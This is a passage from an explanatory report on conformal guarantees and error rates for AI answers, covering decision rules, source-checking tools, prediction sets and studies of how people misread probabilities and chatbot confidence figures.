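| Right answers flagged | 44 of 440 | 6 of 60 |
| Error rate among flagged answers | 52% | 84% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 2.9% | 12.9% |

If the tool raises no flag, the chance of error falls from 12% to about 3% for a common condition and from 40% to about 13% for a rare one. In general, for a check that flags a share s of wrong answers and a share f of right ones,

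chance of error after no flag = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The administrator can now use an unflagged answer about a rare condition, because 13% is below the 15% threshold. But the tool helps more with common conditions. If the administrator looks up only the flagged answers, the average time lost per answer about a common condition falls from 7.2 to 3.1 minutes, so the tool is worth running if it takes less than about 4 minutes per answer. For rare conditions, the average falls only from 9 to 8.2 minutes. Without the tool, the administrator would have looked up all of those answers, and the errors it misses cancel most of the time saved by skipping lookups.

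All of this assumes that the 80% and 10% rates hold for visible answers. If the tool flagged fewer than about 76% of the wrong answers about rare conditions, an unflagged answer about a rare condition would still have more than a 15% chance of being wrong. This is likely if the tool works by asking the model again, as Mohri and Hashimoto's filter does, because the tool would probably miss many of the same errors as the filter. The operator should therefore measure the tool's error rates on visible answers, separately for common and rare conditions.

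The accuracy of one kind of source check varies widely between language models. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models recognise false bibliography entries, such as invented papers or real ones with the wrong authors. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 91% of the false entries and 15% of the genuine ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 48% and 5%. If the administrator's tool had Claude's rates, an answer it didn't flag would have about a 7% chance of being wrong, down from 40% before the check. With Gemini's rates, the chance would be about 27%, and the administrator should still look up the answer.

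The rates also changed from one test to another. Claude's false-alarm rate was 7% in May 2026 and 15% in September. In a smaller experiment with four models, rewording the instructions changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 papers published after its training data ended, its false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%. Their test checks only whether a cited work exists as described, so a tool could do well on it and still accept a painkiller answer that cites a real guideline for a claim the guideline doesn't contain.

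A second check can lower the risk further. If each check flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the chance of error for a rare condition falls from 40% to about 13% when one check raises no flag, and to about 3% when two independent checks raise none. If the second check always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 13%. Two independent checks also reject more right answers, 19% instead of 10%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses this trade-off for a person who questions a language model and checks the details it supplies. Its guarantees don't require the model to be honest, but they depend on how often each check fails. The paper leaves measuring that rate for human reviewers to later work.

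### When a calibrated probability is enough

The administrator and the painkiller user can both use the 12% figure, but they should act on it differently. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general framework that explains why. A decision has possible states (here, the answer is right or wrong), possible actions, a loss for each combination of state and action, and a signal that the person sees before acting. An ideal decision maker works out the probability of each state given the signal and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. With two states and a choice between using and checking, this is the c/L rule.

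The framework also measures the value of information by how much it lowers the ideal decision maker's expected loss. If the administrator doesn't know which conditions are rare, the best option is to check every answer, at 9 minutes per answer. Knowing which are rare lowers the average to 7.5 minutes, so the information is worth 1.5 minutes per answer.

Hullman and colleagues judge decisions by expected loss because judging them by their outcomes can be unfair. A doctor may correctly conclude from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, and the patient may turn out to have psoriasis. If we scored the doctor by the number of correct diagnoses, this would count as an error, and a missed melanoma would count as no worse than a needless referral.

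A user with no other relevant information only needs to compare a calibrated probability, one that matches the observed frequency, with their own threshold. The operator doesn't need to know anyone's c or L. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023) state the general result in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, which is that acting as if calibrated predictions were correct is the best policy among all those based only on the predictions. They also warn that calibrated predictions may not be informative. A service that printed "16.7% chance of error" under every visible answer would be calibrated, but the administrator would have to check all 600.

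Full calibration is hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes, such as a long list of diagnoses, because the data required grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that a weaker property, decision calibration, can be enough. Predictions are decision calibrated if they are right on average among the cases in which the user takes each action. For the administrator, the predicted error rate would have to match the actual rate among the answers used unchecked, and also among the answers looked up. Even a user who plans for the worst situation compatible with that guarantee should then act as if the predictions were correct.

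### When the user knows something the model doesn't

These results assume that the user has no relevant information that the model lacks. Hullman and colleagues point out that the model should then make the decisions at least as well by itself, although an organisation may still want a human in charge for liability reasons. People usually keep a human involved because they expect that person to have more information.

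Suppose the leaflet in the painkiller's box warns against taking it with the user's blood-pressure tablet. The 12% is far too low for this user, because it averages over users whose leaflets agree with the answer and users whose leaflets contradict it. In the most extreme case that Hullman and colleagues describe, the person's own information is enough to determine the truth and the model has no useful information, so following the model's probability would mean ignoring everything the person knows.

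Trusting an answer more when its stated chance of error is low, and less when the user has doubts, is not always the best policy. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that there are infinitely many situations in which the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is a sensible guide, yet no policy that trusts a prediction more as either confidence rises is the best one. The invented figures below give an example.

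| Stated chance of error | Wrong answers when the user has a doubt | Wrong answers when the user has no doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 |
| 20% | 150 of 500 | 50 of 500 |

The stated risks of 10% and 20% are both calibrated, since 100 of the first 1,000 answers are wrong and 200 of the second 1,000. The user's doubts are also informative, because 38% of the doubted answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the others. But a doubted answer has an 80% chance of being wrong if its stated risk is 10%, and a 30% chance if its stated risk is 20%. A user who checks answers that are more than 50% likely to be wrong should therefore check the doubted answers with a stated risk of 10% and use those with a stated risk of 20%, a policy few people would discover. This pattern could arise if the service gives low figures to familiar-looking questions, and users doubt those answers mainly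 when they have noticed something the model missed.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose aligning the model's confidence with the user's own, for instance by calibrating it separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the service would first ask whether the user has any doubts and then show one of the four rates in the table. According to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), perfect alignment also makes learning the best policy from experience more efficient. A service for the general public would find alignment difficult, because it rarely knows what a user thinks before showing the answer.

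### Choosing from a list of candidates

Some systems return a prediction set instead of a single answer. Hullman and colleagues stress that such a set doesn't show which candidates are more likely. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has condition A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. A system with a 95% guarantee then returns the set {B, C}. The table shows three ways the doctor might respond.

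| Response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the set | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Give the set 95% and keep the earlier ranking within it | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Rule out everything else and treat B and C equally | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The second response treats an average over all sets as the probability for this one. The third also ignores the chance that the set is wrong. The doctor could do better with a record of how often each condition occurred when the system returned exactly this set. Few people have such a record, but anyone who does can use its frequencies instead of the 95%.

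When there are a thousand possible labels, a set can still save time by giving the doctor a short list to check first. Hullman and colleagues also cite interviews in which clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. But the researchers conclude that there is no single best way to use a set for a person who wants the lowest average loss.

### Guarding against the worst case

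In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider a more cautious decision maker, who wants the best result they can secure with a given probability, such as 98%. People in finance call this optimising the value at risk. The paper proves that prediction sets designed for this purpose contain all the information this person needs. The best strategy is to find the worst outcome each action could have among the candidates in the set, and choose the action whose worst outcome is best.

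They tested the rule on chest X-rays, using a table that scores four actions for each diagnosis. The first two columns of figures below come from that table, and the last two apply it to a patient whose prediction set contains "normal" and "COVID-19".

| Action | Score if normal | Score if COVID-19 | Worst score | Average if 90% likely to be normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
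| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Further tests | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

A doctor who wants the best average score would do nothing, whereas the worst-case rule would lead to more tests. In the experiment, maximising the average scored highest overall but resulted in no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With the error limit set at 2%, the method of Kiyani and colleagues reduced that share to below 10% and lowered the average score by less than 5%.

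Many users have no reason to care especially about the worst case. The administrator, for example, wants to lose as little time as possible over the year, whichever leaflets the losses come from. Hullman and colleagues accept that worst-case caution may suit some medical decisions, but they do not accept that it suits every use.

The rule can also lead to reckless choices, because it leaves out every outcome outside the set. For a filtered answer with a 10% error limit, the "set" contains only the outcome "no false claim". If that outcome holds, using the answer does no harm and checking it takes 9 minutes, so the rule favours using the answer even if an error would be fatal. A stricter error limit would help, because the set for a doubtful answer would then also include the outcome "false claim".

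Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this for people who care about expected loss. They show that the largest expected loss an action can have is

worst loss inside the set + a × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside it),

where a is the error limit, and the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger. For a filtered answer, using it unchecked comes to a × L and checking it to c, which gives the c/L threshold again. With a 10% limit, that is 6 minutes against 9 for the administrator, and 144 against 9 for a user who could lose a day in hospital.

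The derivation assumes that the guarantee holds for each individual question, which no useful method can provide without further assumptions. Wang and Dobriban nevertheless applied their rule with marginal guarantees, and it worked well. In a version of the X-ray test where most of the losses from wrong treatment were multiplied by ten, their rule almost eliminated critical mistakes, while the worst-case rule did much worse as the error limit rose.

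A guarantee that holds on average across all decisions can also fail for the dangerous ones. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average but not when it recommends surgery. The paper develops a method whose guarantee holds separately for each action. This is difficult because the prediction sets affect which patients get surgery, so adjusting them changes the group the guarantee must cover.

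The corresponding figure for the administrator is the error rate among answers used unchecked. If the administrator runs the source tool on every answer and looks up only the flagged ones, 470 answers go into leaflets without a look-up, and 20 of those (4.3%) are wrong.

### One decision or many

The more answers someone uses, the more likely they are to encounter an error. If each of 20 visible answers has a 16.7% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is about 3.3. The chance of having none is (5/6)^20, or about 3%, if the errors are independent. But if all 20 questions concern one drug, the errors may cluster, because a model that is wrong about the drug may get many of the answers wrong. The expected number is still about 3.3, but the chances of having no errors and of having very many are both higher.

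An institution that relies on the service every day can plan around the average. Over 10,000 independent visible answers at the same error rate, it would expect about 1,667 errors, with a standard deviation of about 37. It can set aside time for corrections and use audits to detect changes in the rate. The savings from right answers can offset the losses from wrong ones, as long as the losses can be added up, like time or money.

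The c/L rule doesn't depend on repetition, so it works for a one-off decision with small stakes. People make many such decisions and can easily make up a few minutes lost on one of them. A person deciding about a dangerous drug combination can't make up the loss this way. A hospital might reasonably adopt a service that helps far more patients than it harms, but each patient would still be right to check an answer that could put them in intensive care.

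It is also very hard to show that an error rate is low enough for a grave decision. If missing an error would be a thousand times worse than having to check, checking is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 0.1%. An operator would need about 3,000 test answers of the relevant kind, with no errors, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. This is much harder than ringing a pharmacist to check one answer. Hullman and colleagues add that people who are liable for individual decisions, such as doctors, may particularly want to know the limits of what is known about the case in front of them.

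The guarantee alone justifies using an answer when the limit it sets for that kind of answer is below the user's threshold. With 60% of outputs visible, the medical service's 10% limit allows at most 16.7% of visible answers to be wrong, ignoring chance variation in the calibration set. That is well below the student's 60% threshold, so the student could use an answer without knowing anything else about it. The guarantee would not be enough for a question about a rare condition, because those answers make up only a sixth of the visible ones and could all be wrong without exceeding the limit. The student would need the 40% figure from the operator's test to justify using such an answer.

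A limit above the threshold doesn't show that checking is worthwhile, because the actual error rate may be much lower than the limit. A hospital that only needs to keep errors below 1,000 in every 10,000 outputs can rely on the 10% limit without knowing which answers are wrong, if its questions come from the same source as the tested ones and it leaves some margin for chance.

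## How readers misunderstand statements about error rates

A user needs to know what an error rate describes before comparing it with a threshold. The statement "at least 90% of our answers contain no false claim" is easy to misread. One user might think that 90% of the text on the screen is true, another that someone has proved this particular answer has a 90% chance of containing no false claim, and a third that the figure is about other people's questions.

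A search of research preprints found no experiment on how laypeople understand a conformal guarantee, so the evidence on how people understand these guarantees comes from researchers' published descriptions of them. Findings on rain forecasts, confidence intervals and cancer risk apply only by analogy. Findings on the confidence figures that chatbots display are closer, but those figures are estimates for single answers and are not backed by a proof.

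### Percentages that don't name their group

American weather forecasts have given the chance of rain as a percentage since 1965. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast means. The pedestrians picked the best and worst of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last one, that when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

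| City | People surveyed | Rain percentages in the mass media by 2002 | Most popular reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days like tomorrow |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Share of the time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Share of the time |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Share of the time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Share of the time |

About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' reading, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. People in those cities ranked it last more often than either of the other readings, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". People who had spent a larger share of their lives with rain percentages were only slightly more likely to choose the right reading (a correlation of 0.2).

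The two wrong readings treat a possible event as certain. Someone who thinks the forecast means rain for 30% of the time assumes that it will rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute these misreadings to the forecast's failure to name the group of cases that the percentage refers to, which leaves people to supply one from their own point of view. In their example, a psychiatrist told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five in every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

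How many people choose each reading depends on the options they are given. In an earlier study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the area reading. Most chose one of two longer options: the chance of rain at one point in the area (39%) or the chance of rain anywhere in the area (56%). The survey of pedestrians is therefore better evidence that people disagree about what the forecast means than of how many hold each view.

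A later study used a different test and also found widespread confusion. For *Probability of Precipitation* (2009), Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols ran three experiments with more than 450 college students in the Pacific Northwest, where it rains often. According to the University of Washington, the first experiment asked students how much of the time, and over how much of the area, a forecast predicted rain. The correct answer to both questions was that the forecast didn't include that information, and only 43% of the students answered both correctly. In the third experiment 52% answered both correctly, and errors were less likely when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain.

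Students who misread the forecast were more likely to say they would carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket. The pedestrians showed a smaller difference in the same direction. On average, those who read the forecast as a percentage of days like tomorrow would take an umbrella on an hour's errand once the chance of rain reached 56%. The threshold was 54% for those who read it as a percentage of the time and 51% for those who read it as a percentage of the region.

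The medical service's label is clearer than the rain forecast because it names the group that the percentage describes, "our answers". A shorter label such as "90% accurate" would leave the group out. A reader could then think that 90% of each answer is true, when the figure means that 90% of answers contain no false claim. That reader would expect a small error somewhere in an answer and might be unprepared for one that is wrong throughout.

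Readers can also be unsure which event a percentage refers to. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, showed 15 people a machine-learning estimate of a sample patient's risk of type 2 diabetes. Some couldn't tell whether the percentage was the chance of having diabetes now or of developing it later, and one asked whether it covered ten years or a lifetime. Another said the accuracy figures were hard to interpret without knowing what the risk measured. Most participants had a scientific or technical background, so a lack of schooling doesn't fully explain these difficulties.

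### A procedure's success rate taken as the chance for one case

Readers can still treat a group's rate as a proven probability for one member, even when the statement names the group. The best-known evidence is about confidence intervals, where the 95% describes a procedure, as the medical service's 90% does.

In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) told psychologists and psychology students about a fictional professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, and asked them to mark six statements as true or false. The researchers counted all six as false because, as in Neyman's theory, the 95% describes the procedure and not the interval from 0.1 to 0.4.

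| Statement, in brief | First-year students who agreed | Master's students who agreed | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean is at least 95% likely to be above 0 | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The true mean is less than 5% likely to be 0 | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The true mean has a 95% chance of lying in the professor's interval | 58% | 50% | 59% |
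| One can have 95% confidence that it lies in that interval | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| If we repeated the experiment, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The 442 first-year students, who had never studied statistical inference, accepted 3.5 of the six statements on average. The 118 researchers who gave usable answers also accepted about 3.5. Only 3% of these researchers rejected all six, and those who rated themselves as more experienced did no better.

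Two psychologists, Miller and Ulrich, objected that respondents may have interpreted the statements correctly. Someone who agrees that the true mean is 95% likely to lie in the interval might mean only that 95% of intervals made this way contain the true mean. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that such readings are correct but are not acceptable versions of the statements because of the reference-class problem. An interval belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the statement doesn't specify which group is meant. They added that nothing in the data suggested respondents had these readings in mind, and that the readings merely restate the definition without indicating where the mean is. The disagreement is partly the old one over direct inference. Neyman would have called the single-case reading a mistake,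 but many philosophers accept it when nothing else is known.

A second objection is that the questionnaire counted every guess of "true" as a misunderstanding, because it treated all its statements as false and didn't allow "don't know" as an answer. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, García-Pérez and colleagues criticised the questionnaire's method and repeated the survey in Spain with two extra statements that they considered correct. The Spanish first-year students accepted the correct statements about as readily as the others, which is what guessing would produce. When 144 master's students could mark the statements they would rather have skipped, all but 15 marked at least one.

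Guessing could explain much of the Dutch result too. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would accept three of the six on average and reject all six about 1.6% of the time, which is not far from what the researchers did. Their answers clearly differed from coin tosses on the statement about the hypothesis that the true mean is 0, but a reader can defend that statement, since an interval that excludes 0 is usually taken as evidence against 0. The last statement, which 58% of the researchers accepted, is harder to defend because the true mean doesn't change from one experiment to the next.

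The survey therefore shows that trained researchers could not reliably recognise what a confidence interval means. It is weaker evidence that they share one particular misreading, because 59% accepted the single-case statement, only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The review also covers later Chinese research in which about 90% of 362 participants accepted at least one false statement, but a single wrong guess was enough to be counted.

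If researchers struggle with a procedure they use at work, users of a medical service will probably struggle with a conformal guarantee, though the likely harm is different. The painkiller user needs a probability for one answer and has to get it from some group of answers. A user who mistakenly thought the operator had proved 90% for this answer would see no reason to look for the more relevant figure, which is 12% wrong among visible answers about common conditions, or to give weight to a leaflet that contradicts the answer.

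### Guarantees that researchers call personal

Specialists have warned that readers will make this mistake with conformal prediction. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) describes the marginal guarantee as "easy to confuse" with a conditional one and says inexperienced users are likely to misread it, as they misread confidence intervals. Hullman and colleagues point out that the guarantee averages over calibration sets and over easier and harder cases, and that descriptions which apply it to a specific prediction set overlook both averages. Neither paper includes a test on readers, but the confusion does appear in medical writing about the method.

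In a *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023) object to AI tools that are accurate only on average. A patient who asks "Are you sure?" wants to know about their own case. They recommend conformal prediction because it provides "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". In their example, a patient with a headache gets a list of possible diagnoses that is guaranteed to contain the true one at a confidence level the doctor chooses, such as 95%.

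Banerji and colleagues never mention that the 95% is an average over patients. The lists could include the true diagnosis for 95% of patients overall and still miss it far more often for, say, pregnant patients, so a pregnant patient who asked "Are you sure?" and heard "95%" could be getting the wrong number. For personalised measures, the commentary cites, among other works, the 2012 paper in which Vovk proved that no useful method can give such a guarantee for every single case without further assumptions.

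The University of Southampton (2023) repeated the claim to a wider public in a press release, saying that conformal prediction can improve the understanding of "uncertainty for each patient".

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman criticised the commentary in a 2024 blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. The first of four misconceptions she identified in papers on medical uses of the method was "individualized uncertainty". In a reply to a reader, she suggested that people see that the list is personal, because the method uses the patient's own details to build it, and conclude that the percentage is personal too.

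Two of the other misconceptions concern changes in the patient population. Some papers describe the score behind the cut-off as a measure of how unusual a new patient is, as if it could detect that the population had changed. Others imply that a guarantee can still hold after such a change without any extra assumptions. The fourth misconception is to underestimate conformal prediction. Some sceptics dismiss it because its simplest version guarantees only an average error rate, and overlook the versions with guarantees for named groups.

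Hullman's list comes from her own reading and includes no count, so it doesn't show how common these errors are. But it is direct evidence of how people misread guarantees, and the people who made the mistakes were writing about the method for other professionals. An operator who gives a correct technical description to a marketing department or a journalist can expect some of the rewritten versions to include the word "personalised".

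### Rates dismissed as being about other people

People who know that a figure comes from a group may also refuse to apply it to themselves. Much of the evidence on this comes from research on cancer risk. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, a meta-analysis, found that 87% of people could recall a risk estimate immediately after receiving it. Fewer than half believed that it was their own risk, and up to 71% thought that their risk was higher.

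Some of these people may have had good reason to think their risk was higher, such as a sister's recent illness that the estimate left out. But if the estimates were right on average, most of the people who thought so were probably mistaken. When a disease is rare, a few people at very high risk usually pull the average up, so most people are below it.

The meta-analysis links its findings to earlier qualitative research, in which people judged their risk by their experiences, culture and own theories of the disease as well as by the risk figure. Laypeople in this research tended to think about risk factors more than probabilities. They had trouble accepting that risk involves uncertainty at all, and trouble applying a population figure to one person.

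In interviews, some women who had received estimates of their breast cancer risk did not identify with the label "increased risk" and preferred their own appraisal, which came mainly from personal experience and the people around them (Woof, McWilliams and colleagues, 2023, *How do women at increased risk of breast cancer make sense of their risk?*). Interviews with 48 women who had learned their ten-year risk through a screening programme showed that their ideas about what causes the disease were often incomplete, so a woman could reject an accurate estimate because it didn't fit her own faulty explanation (Woof, McWilliams and colleagues, 2025, *Illness risk representations underlying women's breast cancer risk appraisals*).

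Participants also trusted the machine-learning estimate of diabetes risk less when it contradicted their expectations, for example when lowering the sample patient's weight raised the predicted risk. Their suspicion may have been justified, because Ngai and colleagues acknowledge that changing one measurement while holding the others fixed can produce unrealistic patients for whom the model is unreliable.

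For conformal guarantees, the closest thing to evidence is a comment under Hullman's post. A reader who had used the method on health insurance claims, with good results, summed up a patient's likely reaction to coverage across a population as "why would I as an individual care". The reader gave the example of a hospital that orders a biopsy whenever the predicted chance of disease reaches 1%. That might be a sensible policy for finding most cases, but a particular patient might still sensibly refuse the biopsy. The patient can accept the rate and reject the hospital's threshold because they weigh the harms of a biopsy and a missed disease differently.

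Another user asks the medical service about a painkiller and ignores the error rate. Unlike the user with porphyria, this user has no specific reason to doubt the rate for their kind of question, and a vague sense that other people ask harder questions doesn't provide one.

### What people take an AI's confidence figure to mean

The closest evidence on AI answers comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which combined interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with Americans who already used chatbots. Only the interviews covered what people take a confidence figure to mean.

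In hour-long sessions in March 2025, the eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects, with indicators such as "85%" or "high confidence". All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they interpreted the indicators differently. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was correct, or as the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

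Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. A few objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains what it measures or how the system calculated it, an objection that applies equally to a guarantee.

The table sets these readings beside those of the rain forecast.

| Type of reading | "30% chance of rain tomorrow" | "85% confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among similar cases | It rains on 30% of days like tomorrow | Not among the reported readings |
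| Chance of a single event | There is a 3 in 10 chance of rain tomorrow | There is an 85% chance that the answer is right |
| Share of the thing itself | It will rain for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region | 85% of the answer is right |
| Support from a source | Three in ten meteorologists expect rain | 85% of the answer comes from its source |
| Completed check | Not among the reported readings | The system has already verified the answer |

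In both columns, the "share" reading treats rain or a partly wrong answer as certain. This similarity supports the view of Gigerenzer and colleagues that when a percentage doesn't specify a group, people supply one themselves. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because eight young people can show that this reading exists but not how common it is.

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. For health questions, 79% said it would be important to know that a chatbot was not confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked elsewhere online or read the chatbot's sources. About 95% said they were at least somewhat confident in their own ability to judge accuracy.

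The experiment suggests that such confidence is often misplaced. In June 2025, 5,151 adults each looked at one screenshot of a correct or incorrect chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The incorrect labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct one. Some people saw no indicator, while others saw source icons, a confidence label, a speech bubble about confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with confident or doubtful wording.

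Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was correct. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. Ratings also averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones, so the indicator and the answer's correctness each made a difference of only 0.15 points. Participants may have paid little attention to the indicators, or understood them in ways that gave little reason to change a rating. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody asked the participants what the indicators meant.

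Initial trust also varied slightly with the type of indicator. It was highest for confidence labels, closely followed by source icons, and lowest for percentages, even though most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Medical answers got lower ratings for accuracy and trust than the others. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators had weaker effects on medical questions, but they found no significant difference between topics in the effect of high versus low confidence.

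After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. This is to be expected, since someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate of whether it is. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 points for people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 for those who had seen low confidence. Participants had no decision to make and saw only one answer each, so the small effects may not carry over to people who use a chatbot every day.

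Warren and colleagues think that someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will check too little. A conformal guarantee could encourage that reading even more than a confidence figure does, because a factuality filter has screened the painkiller answer before the user sees it and the label includes the words "no false claim". But neither a pharmacist nor anyone else has checked what the answer says about the two drugs.

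## How guarantees and accuracy figures change what people do

People can misread a percentage and still act sensibly, or understand it and ignore it, so their decisions need to be studied separately from their understanding. Three early experiments, all from 2024, recorded decisions by people who were shown conformal prediction sets. The medical service filters text instead, so the results apply to its label only by analogy. A search of preprints found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that repeated these experiments.

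### Lists of candidates with a guarantee

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, between 92% and 98% of the time depending on the task, and participants knew the rate. The conformal set was shorter when the model was confident, often just a single label.

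In all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the Reddit comments, they were right 59.1% of the time instead of 55.4%. The sets did not consistently save time. The guarantee helped people mainly by narrowing their choice. The benefit was largest when the set contained one label, and accuracy fell to 56.9% in a follow-up with slightly longer lists for the comments (2.8 labels on average instead of 2.5).

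Participants picked a label from the conformal set 92% to 99% of the time, almost exactly the stated rate. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of the sets may show people when to trust them. But matching the rate doesn't by itself mean that people used the sets well. Someone who picks a label outside a 92% set in 8% of cases gains only if the set is wrong in those cases, and someone who does so at random would do better to always pick from the set. The model's own first choice was also more accurate than the assisted humans in two of the three tasks, by 67.2% to 59.1% on the comments. For some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, people with the sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

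In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test, in which most photographs were unlike the calibration data. They had 599 people label 16 photographs each, with 1,000 labels to choose from. Twelve of the 16 were so badly blurred or covered in artificial snow and frost that the 95% guarantee no longer applied. Over all the photographs, 41% of the labels were right when participants saw no prediction, 63% when they saw the model's top prediction, 64% when they saw its top ten and 66% when they saw a conformal set.

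The differences were larger on the damaged photographs that were hard for the model. The table splits these by the average length of the conformal set.

| What participants saw | Right label shown (sets of about 30) | People right | Right label shown (sets of about 91) | People right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top prediction | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
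| Conformal set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

A single wrong prediction left people worse off than no prediction. The conformal sets avoided that harm because they grew when the model was unsure, so they still contained the right label nine times in ten. The theorem did not guarantee this, and a different kind of damage to the inputs could have lowered that rate. Even with these sets, people found the right label only about half the time, and with 91 candidates to choose from they did no better than people working without the model's help.

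On undamaged but hard photographs, the sets were useful when they were short. Participants answered correctly 74% of the time with sets of about eight labels, compared with 65% with the top ten predictions and 56% with the top prediction alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. With sets of about 51 labels, accuracy fell to 53%. On easy damaged photographs, accuracy was 80% with the sets, the lowest of the three displays, and 90% with the single prediction. Participants seem not to have noticed these differences. When asked what they would pay to use their display again, they offered an average of $1.70 to $1.84 for each kind, although no display had raised their average bonus by more than a dollar.

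### Equal guarantees and unequal help

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether a guarantee that holds separately for each group leads to fairer decisions than one that holds only on average. Their 600 participants guessed either people's occupations, from photographs or short biographies, or the emotion in an actor's voice. The groups were made up of the people being judged, such as older people in the photographs, not the participants.

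A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw one of three kinds of set, all designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The table compares two of these kinds, one with an ordinary marginal guarantee and one with a separate guarantee for each group. Each figure is the odds of a right answer divided by the odds for unaided participants, so 1.34 means 34% higher odds.

| Who was being judged | Marginal guarantee | Guarantee for each group |
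|---|---|---|
| Photographs: younger people | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs: older people | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
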